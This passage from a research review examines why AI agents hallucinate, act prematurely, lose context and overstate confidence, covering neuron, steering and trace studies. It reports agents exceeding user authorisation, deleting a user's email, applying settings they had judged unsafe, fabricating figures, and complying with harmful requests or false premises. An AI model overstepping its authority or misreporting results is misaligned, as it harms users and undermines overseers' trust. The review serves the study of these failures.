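After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted the decoded belief better, even though that belief had become less certain, so the better choices didn't seem to come from a clearer picture of the grid. But these results depend on rough estimates of what the agent valued. In new situations, the estimates predicted only 29.2% of its moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The poorer fit before reasoning may therefore come partly from a poor estimate of the agent's preferences.

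The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced the model to choose a move. This let them track commitment within a single run, whereas Mehta and Datta compared repeated runs. The model committed at a median of 49% of the way through its reasoning, after changing its preference six times on average. These changes rarely followed a corrected belief. The model also answered questions about nearby walls, the key and the door, and only 14 of 682 changes of move (2.1%) coincided with any of those answers becoming right or wrong. In three other cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and still chose to move into it.

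Changing the reasoning text strongly affected the model's choice of move. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence claiming that the model's second choice was correct, it nearly always switched if it had been only moderately confident. Even when it had given its first choice a probability of at least 95%, it switched in 62.5% of cases. When they gave the model reasoning copied from a different position, it assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that suited the copied reasoning, and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made on the grid in the prompt.

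Targeted edits to the model's internal activity produced the intended move 3.6% of the time, no more often than random edits. The information that a probe detects may not control the model's choice, or the edits may have been too crude. The study covers one model in one simple environment, so other agents may behave differently.

### Reading correctly and choosing wrongly

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested the same distinction on a larger scale with household simulations, text games, customer service and other agent tasks. It compared seventeen fast systems that pick an action from a list without writing any reasoning with the reasoning model GPT-6.1. For each of 19,663 situations, the researchers asked for the next action and, separately, for facts such as whether the last action had succeeded.

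In the six most accurate systems, including GPT-6.1, 73% to 85% of the wrong actions came in situations where the system got every measured fact right. A high share is expected even if misreading leads to errors, because these systems read most situations correctly. JEV, one of the six, got every fact right in 83% of situations. It chose wrongly in 21% of those and in 38% of the rest. Misreading made errors more likely, but reading correctly was far from enough to prevent them. Some of the errors may not be real, because actions as good as the accepted ones were sometimes scored as wrong.

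The facts in these questions also don't always determine the right action, so Li and colleagues built 1,200 situations where they do. Each has an ordered list of rules, and the system must apply the first one whose condition holds. JEV read the facts almost perfectly, and it always chose correctly when given only the rules and a list of the facts. When it had to use the full history, its accuracy was 79.1%. Adding its own earlier answers about the facts raised this to 96.8%, although the history already contained that information.

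Other systems failed for different reasons. Clef often acted on true but irrelevant facts, and removing these raised its accuracy by 33 points to 92.4%. GPT-6.1 scored 92.8% with the full history, and most of its errors came from misreading facts. On real household tasks, listing the facts raised JEV's score by only about 5 points, while telling it the next sub-goal raised it by 16.3.

Removing the history cut the strong systems' accuracy to between 14% and 24% on household tasks that required remembering an earlier observation, so those systems were using the history. In a customer service test, researchers edited one field in a record so that the company's policy required a different action. Four strong systems answered every factual question about the edited records correctly but changed their action in only 22% to 57% of cases. Restoring lost context wouldn't fix these failures, because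 the systems had already read the facts correctly.

GPT-6.1 also made the opposite mistake to premature action. In customer-service cases where it was expected to call a tool, typically to make a change the user had just confirmed, it replied to the user instead 16.7% of the time.

### What the results imply for each view

The models that ignored stated penalties behaved much as the scoring view predicts, because they had reason to hold back and answered anyway. Aggarwal's training shows that example answers can teach a small model to hold back. But none of these experiments changed a reward, so they don't show that rewards created the habit of answering anyway. The unnecessary tool calls and GPT-6.1's extra caution are also evidence against a uniform push to finish quickly. Training could still have caused both, if it penalized tool calls lightly and unconfirmed changes heavily.

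The uncertainty view needs narrowing because models often have a usable signal of their own uncertainty, so a complete lack of self-knowledge can't explain most of these failures. But the signal was weaker for factual questions, and the models' stated confidence was too high to support good decisions when penalties were heavy. Developers may have to both improve the signal and build a harness that acts on it.

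The edited customer records provide the best support here for the view that learned patterns override context, because the systems could read the deciding fact but mostly kept to the old action. The copied reasoning complicates that view because it was also part of the context and had more influence than the grid. Text in the context can therefore override the evidence too, which fits the idea that an agent's early guess becomes a premise for what follows.

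Different repairs worked for each agent, which supports the view that the faults are separate. JEV needed the facts gathered in one place, Clef needed fewer distractions, and GPT-6.1 needed to read more accurately. Several faults can therefore produce a gap between what a model knows and what it does, so finding that gap in two agents doesn't show that their faults share a cause.

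## Whether the failures share machinery inside the model

JEV, Clef and GPT-6.1 needed different repairs, but a single component inside each could still cause several of its failures. If the same few parts of the publisher's agent lead it to invent a column, sound sure of it and send the mail, researchers should be able to find those parts and reduce their activity.

Researchers look for units inside the model whose activity predicts one failure, change that activity while the model runs, and check whether other behaviours change too. The units are often neurons. Each neuron computes one number per token, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the model's working state in proportion to that number. A model with four billion parameters has about 350,000 neurons. Researchers can scale the activations of chosen neurons, or "steer" the model by adding their own pattern, called a direction,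 to its working state.

A neuron whose activity predicts errors may not cause them, because it may just be active on hard questions. Changing its activity is a better test of cause. But a large enough change to any neurons will damage a model, so the experiment also needs a comparison with randomly chosen neurons.

### Neurons that predict wrong answers

The most ambitious search of this kind is by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*. They asked models each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining. For the words that gave the answer, they measured how much each neuron contributed:

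contribution = size of the neuron's output / size of its whole layer's output

They then fitted a sparse regression to predict errors from these contributions. The fit includes a penalty for every neuron used, so most neurons get a weight of zero. The neurons with positive weights, which are more active when the answer is wrong, are the H-Neurons. They made up less than 0.04% of the neurons in each of the six models.

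To test the detector, Gao and colleagues used new trivia, other general questions, biomedical questions, and questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes an invented medicine. They compared it with a detector built on the same number of random neurons. These are the percentages of answers that each detector classified correctly:

| Model | Trivia, random neurons | Trivia, H-Neurons | Invented things, random neurons | Invented things, H-Neurons |
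|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 61.7 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 91.1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 61.1 | 81.0 | 57.4 | 86.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.0 | 76.9 | 56.9 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 65.2 | 83.6 | 58.2 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.1 | 70.1 | 50.6 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.4 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 96.7 |

H-Neurons also beat random neurons by 7 to 17 points on the general and biomedical questions. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, where H-Neurons did worse than random neurons. In that model, the neurons that predict misremembered facts don't seem to predict pure inventions.

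### Over-compliance as a proposed common cause

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by factors from 0, which silences them, to 3. They measured how often the models accepted a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), adopted false information from the prompt, gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it, or helped with a harmful request. All four behaviors generally became more common as the factor rose. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If those slopes are in percentage points per unit of the factor, raising it from 0 to 3 made the behaviors more common by roughly 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones.

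They conclude that hallucination is one form of over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when doing so is untruthful or unsafe. A user who asks a question expects an answer, so the model supplies one. This explanation goes beyond the scoring view because it also links guessing to flattery and harmful obedience, which no trivia benchmark rewards.

The effects weren't always steady. As the scaling factor rose, Gemma-3-4B gave in to doubting users more often at first, then less often. Gao and colleagues also describe no comparison with random neurons for the scaling tests, although they made one for detection. Scaling may damage a model and make it miss false premises, which could explain part of the rise in compliance, but damage is a less natural explanation for why silencing the neurons lowered compliance.

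The H-Neurons paper traces these neurons to pretraining, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that errors begin there. Detectors built on the post-trained models predicted errors in the corresponding base models, and in most models post-training changed the H-Neurons less than other neurons. But the paper scaled the neurons' activations only in post-trained models, so the neurons could have predicted errors from the start and become linked to compliance during post-training.

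### What later studies confirm

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model, and the detection result replicated. In the ordinary Gemma, four to nine neurons were enough for an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia and 0.97 on biomedical questions, but only 0.63 on a set of general web questions.

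The particular neurons matter much less than the original study implied. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three sets of questions, 19 had close substitutes, which are other neurons with activity correlated at more than 0.7. When two neurons are closely correlated, a sparse regression tends to keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily, so refitting it on resampled data gave noticeably different selections.

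The neurons selected for trivia and biomedicine had four in common, far more than chance would produce, but those selected for biomedicine and the web questions had none. The trivia detector still worked well on biomedical questions, with an AUROC of 0.87. The signal seems to be spread over many neurons, so a detector built for one subject can work on another even if a new search there would select different neurons.

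Changing the neurons had little effect on accuracy:

| Model and questions | Unchanged | H-Neurons silenced | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Silencing the neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 0.9 points. Both drops are statistically significant, and Cavus and colleagues take them as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But if the neurons caused wrong answers, silencing them should have raised accuracy. Accuracy may have fallen because the study counts refusals as wrong, so a model that had become more willing to decline would score lower. Silencing may also have damaged the model generally, which the researchers did not test for. On trivia, silencing random neurons produced a drop more than half as large.

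Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found an even smaller effect on the rate of wrong answers in three models. Silencing the neurons changed the rate by 0.2 percentage points and tripling their activity changed it by less than 0.1, neither of which was significant. Across five models, detectors had an average AUROC of 0.78 on the subject they were trained on and 0.56 on other subjects. They conclude that hallucination has no universal signature. However, the subjects include moral judgements, the sentiment of financial news and security flaws in code, and the study counts any wrong answer as a hallucination, even when the model has only misjudged the tone of a headline and invented nothing. The poor transfer therefore partly reflects how different these tasks are.

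A small sample of neurons can help predict when a model will get a factual question wrong, but the evidence doesn't support the idea that those particular neurons produce the error. It is still unclear whether they are linked to over-compliance, because neither follow-up repeated the tests with false premises, misleading text, doubting users or harmful requests.

### What over-compliance predicts for the other failures

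Even if the link is real, it fits some of the four failures better than others. It fits an agent that invents `lapsed_on`, because the agent is supplying what the task seems to need. The publisher asked the agent to show the list before sending the mail, and a generally compliant agent would have done both, so premature action fits only if the agent obeys one request more readily than another.

Over-compliance should make an agent less likely to ignore information in its context. In the test with false information, compliance means following the text in the prompt instead of the model's own knowledge, and amplifying the H-Neurons made models do this more. An agent that writes `lapsed_on` despite having the table description in its context follows the text too little. If one mechanism controlled both failures, increasing over-compliance should therefore reduce this kind of context loss. Over-compliance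 might still help explain why an agent accepts its own earlier guess as a premise, since that guess is also text in its context.

Overconfidence also fits awkwardly. A model that gives up a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?" doesn't behave like one that overrates its answers. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Cavus and colleagues measured stated confidence. Both studies used single questions or short exchanges, without tools or long tasks, so they don't show whether the same neurons matter in an agent's work.

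Compliance may not be a single thing inside a model either. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separate directions for agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. In three models, steering along the direction for false agreement changed that behaviour without affecting the other two. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared giving in to users on facts and on opinions. In Gemma-3-12B, each direction controlled both behaviours about equally well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction for opinions changed the rate of giving in on opinions by 59%, while the direction for facts changed it by 19%. Gemma may therefore have something like a common mechanism for both behaviours, while Llama may have two.

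### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

Other researchers studied what makes a model answer instead of declining, and found in 2025 experiments that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku declined by default. Any question activated a group of internal features (patterns of activity with a recognisable meaning) that pushed the model towards saying it couldn't answer, but features for familiar names suppressed that group. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologised when asked about the unknown name Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a sport at random.

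This suggests how some hallucinations arise. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The familiar name had partly switched off the default of declining, although the model didn't have the answer. Suppressing the familiarity features strongly enough made it decline. The account is incomplete, though, because activating the features for unknown names didn't make the model decline a question about Jordan.

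*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. The paper used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity down into many simpler patterns, only a few of them active at once. Some patterns were active almost only for players, films, songs and cities the model could recall facts about, and others almost only for those it could not. Adding the "unknown" pattern made the smallest model decline to answer nearly every question, and removing it from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

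The patterns came from the base model but controlled refusals in the chat model. Post-training had apparently linked an existing signal to a new behaviour, refusal. It could have linked the H-Neurons to compliance in the same way.

The familiarity signal also had a small effect on the confidence the model expressed. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a certain player or film. Adding the "known" pattern when the name was unfamiliar moved its answer slightly towards "yes", and adding the "unknown" pattern when the name was familiar moved it towards "no". But the model already leaned towards "yes" for names it didn't know, so the signal had only limited influence on what it claimed to know.

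Two follow-ups from 2026 distinguish between recognising a name and acting on that recognition. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), named after a family of Polish models, found that a probe could tell famous people from invented ones almost perfectly, even in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but that the models it studied hardly ever declined to answer. Given the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B consistently declined to answer about 24 of 42 invented athletes, 28 of 42 real but obscure ones and 7 of 42 well-known ones.

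*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) then steered Gemma-4-12B. Lowering the familiarity signal made the model decline every question about well-known people, and raising it made the model answer every question about obscure or invented ones. Steering along a second direction, in a later layer, stopped the refusals without changing the familiarity signal. A model can therefore represent a name as unfamiliar and still answer, which is an example of the unused signal described by the uncertainty view.

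Familiarity with a subject could plausibly contribute both to inventing an answer and to failing to abstain. It could also contribute to premature action, if an agent skips a lookup because the subject seems familiar. The publisher's agent may have treated its customer table as known because customer tables are a familiar subject. A researcher could test this by lowering the familiarity signal in an agent with a search tool and counting whether it searches more often.

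### A separate circuit for stated confidence

Stated confidence seems to have its own machinery. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, had two models with three billion parameters answer a factual question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they copied the conversation and replaced only that answer with the correct one. They then concentrated on the cases where the model was more confident in its wrong answer than in the correct one.

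They compared the two versions and traced the excess confidence to a small circuit, mostly in the middle and later layers. Fewer than 0.6% of the model's internal connections reproduced more than 85% of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74% to 79% of it. The most important components were largely the same across the three sets of questions.

The circuit responded to whichever answer the conversation contained, largely regardless of whether that answer was correct. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this circuit may impose high confidence by default. It differed from the circuit the models used to recall facts, which ran through earlier layers. This difference is evidence against a single mechanism for inventing an answer and overrating it, at least in these small models.

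Steering ten components of this circuit improved calibration over all the questions, including those the models got right. On one question set, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 49 to 11 percentage points for Qwen2.5-3B and from 57 to 2 for Llama-3.2-3B. Better calibration doesn't imply better discrimination between right and wrong answers. The study also didn't test whether steering made the models invent fewer answers. Such a reduction would be direct evidence of a link with hallucination.

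### Calling a tool and filling in the call

For agents, the closest test compares different mistakes with tools. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studied six models with up to 14 billion parameters. The models sometimes failed to call a tool they needed, called one they didn't need, or called the right one with wrong details. The first mistake is a form of premature action, and the last can include invented details.

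Detectors based on neuron activity recognised all three mistakes, with AUROCs from 0.86 to 1.00. In six layers of one model, the researchers compared the top 1,000 neurons for each mistake. Needless calls and wrong details shared 18 neurons, against 17 expected by chance, and the other pairs shared fewer than expected. This is weak evidence of separate machinery, because random neurons detected the mistakes almost as well as the selected ones. When a signal is spread that widely, two small selections can have few neurons in common even if the mistakes have a common source. A search across all layers found a small overlap.

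Steering gives better evidence. It could make the models call tools more or less often, but it didn't change the rate of wrong details. Most of the information about whether to call a tool appeared in the later layers, while the information about wrong details was spread evenly through the model.

Needless and missing calls are easier to connect, since both depend on how readily a model calls tools. Steering Qwen3-14B away from calls cut its rate of calling unavailable tools from 42% to 2%, but its correct calls also fell from 77% to 58%. Ke and colleagues avoided this trade-off by steering only when a detector predicted a mistake. Averaged over the six models, needless calls fell from 13.1% to 2.6% and correct use of needed tools rose from 68.9% to 83.1%. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) also corrected both overuse and underuse with a single adjustable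 setting.

Whether a model calls tools by default may depend on the harness. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that the text that sets a model up as an agent inclines it to call tools, and that the meaning of a request can suppress this inclination. If such an agent skipped a lookup it needed, something in the request would have suppressed the call.

*Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake that combines two of the failures. In "tool bypass", a model makes up a result instead of calling the tool that would provide it. A stronger tendency to call tools should prevent this, but it would not necessarily help if the publisher's agent called the database with a wrong detail, `lapsed_on`, in the query.

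## Whether the failures occur together in agents' work

Agents do query databases using invented names. In *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, Roig (2025) read the full records, or traces, of 900 runs by three models. The agents created files, copied lines from long texts, computed statistics from data files and queried databases. Each model attempted ten tasks 30 times, with at most 20 turns per run and one tool call per turn.

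Roig noted patterns of failure as they recurred, without starting from a list, and found four: acting without checking the facts first, replacing something missing with a plausible substitute, getting distracted by irrelevant data, and fragile execution, such as repeating a malformed tool call.

### Guessed names and what followed

The smallest model, IBM's Granite 4 Small, behaved much like the publisher's agent. Asked a question about orders, it queried a table called `orders`, but the table's name was `enterprise_orders`. After the error it listed the tables, guessed a column name and got another error. In the 13 of 30 runs that succeeded, it eventually called the tool that describes the tables. In some of the failed runs it kept guessing columns, and in others it dropped the user's restriction to one region and counted orders from all regions. The runs that dropped the restriction contain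 an invented name, a skipped lookup and an ignored instruction, in that order.

A guess can do more harm when it doesn't cause an error message. On another task, Granite filtered for the region "SW" without checking which region codes the table used. The query ran but wrongly returned zero, and Granite never checked the result.

Guesses were also common in runs that succeeded. Llama 4 Maverick guessed the column name `age` instead of `AGE_YRS`, and its code hid the error and produced an average age of 0.0. After reading back this impossible figure, Maverick looked up the real column names and corrected the code. In 21 of its 22 successful runs on this task, it recovered from an early mistake in roughly this way. Roig concludes that recovering from mistakes predicts success better than avoiding them, but gives no statistic for this.

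Other traces contain one failure without the others. When asked about a company that wasn't in the database, DeepSeek V3.1 sometimes searched for it, found that it was missing and reported figures for a company with a similar name. This was not premature action, because it had done the lookup, and it often mentioned the substitution. In another run, Maverick couldn't get its code to work and saved invented figures as its answer. It had apparently recognised that it lacked the data, because it first wrote "let's proceed with a hypothetical example".

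Granite also made the opposite mistake. In 4 of its 11 failures on one database task, it read the description of the tables and then reported that a table it needed was missing, although the relevant one was there.

Roig's categories match the four failures only in part:

| Roig's category | Example | Nearest of the four failures |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without checking | Querying `orders` before looking up the table names | Premature action, usually with a hallucinated name |
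| Substituting something missing | Using a similarly named company's figures | Hallucination, if the agent presents them as the right company's |
| Distraction by irrelevant context | Building folders in the wrong place after seeing another path, although the task gave the right one | Context loss |
| Fragile execution | Repeating a tool call with a missing bracket | None |

Overconfidence has no category of its own. Roig describes Maverick as overconfident but didn't measure any model's confidence.

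### Whether the patterns rise and fall together

The number of successful runs out of 30 shows how much depended on the task:

| Task | Granite 4 Small | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two statistics from one file | 0 | 22 | 30 |
| Six questions about four files | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| One database question, four tables | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Six database questions | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| One database question, six tables | 19 | 19 | 20 |

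On the single question with four tables, DeepSeek inspected the tables first in every run. With six tables, three of them irrelevant, it did hardly better than Granite. All ten of its failures there came from multiplying order amounts by a price from an irrelevant table, although the amounts already gave the revenue. DeepSeek's habit of looking things up evidently did not stop it from using irrelevant data. This counts against a single cause for acting before looking things up and being distracted by irrelevant data, at least in DeepSeek.

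A comparison with an older model, however, suggests that several of the failures may share a cause. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 have the same architecture but different post-training, and V3 scored 59.4% on the full set of 19 tasks, while V3.1 scored 92.2%. Roig attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning. If that training made the model guess less, substitute less and recover better, it changed something that several failures share. But none of the 900 traces come from V3, so we can't tell from them which failures became rarer.

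Roig also reports that scores rose when the instructions named a failure. Telling Granite to start with the table descriptions raised its score on the four-table question from 13 to 30 out of 30. On DeepSeek's six questions, a hint to examine the tables and count a missing company as zero raised average success from 52.9% to 87.5%. DeepSeek applied the instruction about companies, but most of its remaining failures involved missing order statuses, a very similar gap that the hint hadn't mentioned.

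Roig doesn't report how often two failures occurred in the same run. The closest figures are for Maverick's 28 failures on the six questions about four files. In 14 of them its output collapsed into repetition, and in 12 it filtered by order number instead of order amount. Some runs had both problems. Chance alone would produce about six such runs, so without the actual number we can't tell whether the two problems are linked.

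The study has other limits. It has one listed author and reports no measure of agreement between readers. All three models date from 2025 and ran without a reasoning mode, and the tasks deliberately included missing companies and irrelevant tables. Roig first tried to have language models read the traces, but they described plausible patterns that closer inspection often did not support.

### Why failed runs contain more hallucinations

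*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger set of tests, run by government AI institutes from several countries. The exercise relied partly on language models to label its traces. In the cybersecurity part, two open models tried to find hidden strings in deliberately insecure systems, with ten attempts at each of 119 tasks. Hallucination appeared in an average of 94.7% of failed runs and 47.8% of successful ones.

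The difference is large, but failed runs were also much longer. With the standard prompt they averaged 133 messages, against 28 for successful runs. Suppose every message had the same chance of containing a hallucination, whether or not the run later succeeded. For 47.8% of runs with 28 messages to contain at least one, that chance has to be about 2.3% per message. The share of runs with 133 messages that contain at least one is then

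1 − (1 − 0.023)^133 ≈ 95%

That is almost exactly the observed figure, so run length alone could produce the whole difference. The calculation treats every run as average in length, though, and it doesn't show that length is the explanation, because hallucinations may have made some runs longer by causing the agent to act on false information.

Difficulty could also produce both failure and hallucination. An agent that can't solve a task will fail it, and has more reason to invent a solution. Some of the difficulty came from the test environment. On one of the two benchmarks, problems with internet access affected almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks but few of the easy ones. In one task, the instructions gave the agent a false premise by naming a file `encrypt.txt` when it was really `encrypt.py`, and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail.

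The definition of hallucination also adds to the association. It includes any factually incorrect, misleading or unjustified information, so a failed run that submits a wrong string can count as hallucination just because its answer is wrong. In another part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, human annotators looked for invented content, such as nonexistent tools or task details, and judged at least 89% of outputs free of it. That part also used different models and tasks, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show how much the definition mattered.

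Comparing the two cybersecurity models, labelled E and F in the exercise, is more informative about a shared cause. If a tendency to answer no matter what produced most hallucinations, the model that gave up more readily should have hallucinated less.

| Behaviour | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, share of runs | 66.4% | 75.7% |
| Called a nonexistent tool, share of runs | 2% | 33% |
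| Gave up, share of failed runs with the standard prompt | Under 10% | About 40% |
| Repeated the same tool call three or more times in a row, share of runs | 28.9% | 12.4% |

Model F gave up far more often than the other model and still hallucinated more. Two models are too few to establish a general rule, and giving up on a whole task differs from admitting doubt about one fact. Even so, the failures don't form a single scale that ranks models from better to worse.

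### What is known about the deleted inbox

Some evidence comes from accidents outside the laboratory. In February 2026, Summer Yue's agent deleted her email. Whatever the cause, this was premature action, because the agent could have asked her first.

Yue's explanation, that the deletion happened because compaction dropped her instruction, is plausible but remains an inference. In the later recreation, an agent could lose the rule without deleting anything, or delete mail with the rule restated. So even if the summary lacked the instruction, that would not prove that the loss caused this deletion. Only rerunning the same session with the instruction restored could test that.

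### How often agents exceed their authority

A single accident is also weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent that posts a question there from the user's account has exceeded its authority, even if it then finds the right fix. A simulated user was available throughout and refused any forbidden action the agent proposed.

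The researchers tested four current models with two levels of reasoning and three harnesses, in 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of the runs, the agent took an action that the task's author had listed as unauthorised. The rate was lowest for GPT-5.6 Sol (10.5%) and highest for GLM 5.3 (26.6%), both with high reasoning in OpenAI's harness.

The harnesses differed little on average, with rates between 18.1% and 19.7%, but the choice of harness can matter for a particular model. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness, 14.0% in OpenHands and 18.9% in Anthropic's. Each harness kept its own instructions and way of managing context, so something outside the model's parameters probably contributed to the difference.

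General ability doesn't explain these results well. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of the tasks, yet they had the lowest and highest rates of overstepping. Across the 24 combinations of model, reasoning level and harness, completion and overstepping were uncorrelated. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs they completed and, by the study's totals, in about 20% of the ones they didn't. In the cybersecurity tests, hallucination was twice as common in failed runs as in successful ones, so hallucination and overstepping follow different patterns.

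More reasoning made almost no difference to overstepping, which was 19.3% at the low setting and 19.1% at the high one. In the test with pairs of similar scientists, more reasoning cut Claude's and DeepSeek's errors by over 70%. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that models misremember facts and overstep limits for different reasons.

Agents departed from their instructions more often under ordinary pressure than under attack. In 87 pairs of tasks, the rate was 23.5% when something harmless could lead the agent to exceed its instructions and 17.6% when malicious text was meant to make it disobey.

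Agents exceeded their authority less often when they asked the user before finishing. They asked in 31.8% of runs, and exceeded their authority in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning level and subject area. Some agents may be more careful about both asking and respecting limits. But the simulated user refused forbidden actions, so asking may have prevented them directly. Some tasks may also make the limit more obvious, which would both prompt a question and discourage overstepping.

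The 19.2% rate comes from tasks built around known accidents, and everyday work may prompt forbidden actions less often. The test also counts only the forbidden actions listed for each task, so it misses any others. Each task has a five-minute limit, so the rates are weak evidence about long jobs in which compaction might drop a rule.

### Pursuing a goal without checking it

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. It tests for a broader tendency the paper calls "blind goal-directedness", which means pursuing a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or suitable in context. The 90 tasks are split equally among harmless requests that become harmful in context, ambiguous requests, and contradictory or impossible ones.

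In one ambiguous task, the agent had to run a script to tidy a folder that held two scripts. Agents often chose one by its name without opening it, and the script deleted all the files. This is premature action based on an unsupported premise, much like the publisher's email.

The nine models showed an intention to pursue the goal blindly in 80.8% of tasks on average, and fully carried out that intention in 41.3%. The researchers had refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably produced the behaviour, so these rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, are no longer current.

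The results by group do allow a rough test of whether the three forms go together. Across the nine models, the correlations between the rates for each pair of groups, calculated from the published table, are:

| Pair of groups | Correlation across models |
|---|---|
| Harmful context and ambiguous requests | 0.69 |
| Harmful context and contradictory goals | 0.59 |
| Ambiguous requests and contradictory goals | 0.81 |

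Models prone to one form tended to be prone to the others. With only nine models, the weakest of these correlations could be due to chance. The same language model judged all three forms using the same general instructions, which could have made the rates more alike.

Ability doesn't seem to explain the similarity. Llama-3.2-11B, a small model, showed blind intentions in 88.8% of tasks, and the far more capable GPT-5 did in 85.5%. The three models trained to operate computers had the lowest rates, between 63.3% and 73.3%. That is compatible with training as a common cause, though those models differ from the others in many ways. The small models also carried out far fewer of their intentions, 17.7% for Llama against 45.5% for GPT-5, so counting only completed actions would make Llama look more careful than GPT-5.

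Some of the traces show blind pursuit without overconfidence or hallucination. A user asked Claude Sonnet 4 for a 20,000-gigabyte swap partition (a reserved area of the disk) on a 54-gigabyte disk. The model identified the request as unsafe and unrealistic, but continued because the user had asked for it. OpenAI's o4-mini identified a requested change to file permissions as insecure and recommended a safer setting, but then applied the insecure one. Both agents already had the information they needed to hold back, so better information would not have stopped them.

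### Counting failures that share a run

Large collections of traces should be a good place to look for failures that occur together. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorted the failures in 1,642 traces from teams of agents into 14 types. Its taxonomy, MAST, is now commonly used to label traces. Loss of conversation history made up 2.8% of the failures, and not asking for clarification made up 6.8%. These are shares of all failures, so we can't tell from them whether the two types occurred in the same runs.

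*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST types to agents that carry out investigations and compared failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect verification, in which an agent checks a wrong result and approves it, differed most between the two groups.

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
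| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 50% |

Approving a wrong result implies overconfidence, so the same doubts apply here as to the hallucination figures. GPT-OSS-120B's failed runs also had high rates of nearly every other type of failure, while Gemini's had lower rates. Pooling the two models' runs could therefore inflate the lift between failures, as in the legal benchmark.

Overlapping labels can also create a link between failures, as broad definitions of hallucination do. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which examines where teams of agents fail, groups descriptions of failures into themes. One theme, with 64 descriptions, is stating incorrect counts without confirming them, which combines a false statement with a skipped check.

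Collecting only failed runs distorts the picture in the opposite direction. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, an agent invents a fact in 20% and independently skips a needed lookup in 20%. Both mistakes happen in 40 runs, exactly one happens in 320, and neither happens in 640. If either mistake makes a run fail, 360 runs fail, and each mistake appears in 200 of them. Someone who saw only the failed runs would expect about 111 to contain both mistakes by chance, but would find 40. The lift would be 0.36, which wrongly suggests that each mistake makes the other less likely.

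Researchers often save only the failed runs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. A random sample of 50 runs was enough to find every broad category, but even 2,000 runs didn't always contain every detailed type. Pairs of rare types are even harder to find, because if two independent types each occur in 1% of runs, the expected number of runs containing both is about 0.3 out of 3,211. A single shared run would therefore be weak evidence that the two types are related.

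A better count would come from running one model in one harness on the same task many times and including the successful runs. Separate judges would label each failure without seeing the other labels, and record the step at which it first appeared. Comparing runs only up to the same step would remove the effect of run length. If hallucination and skipped lookups still occurred together more often than chance predicts, differences between models and tasks could not be the reason.

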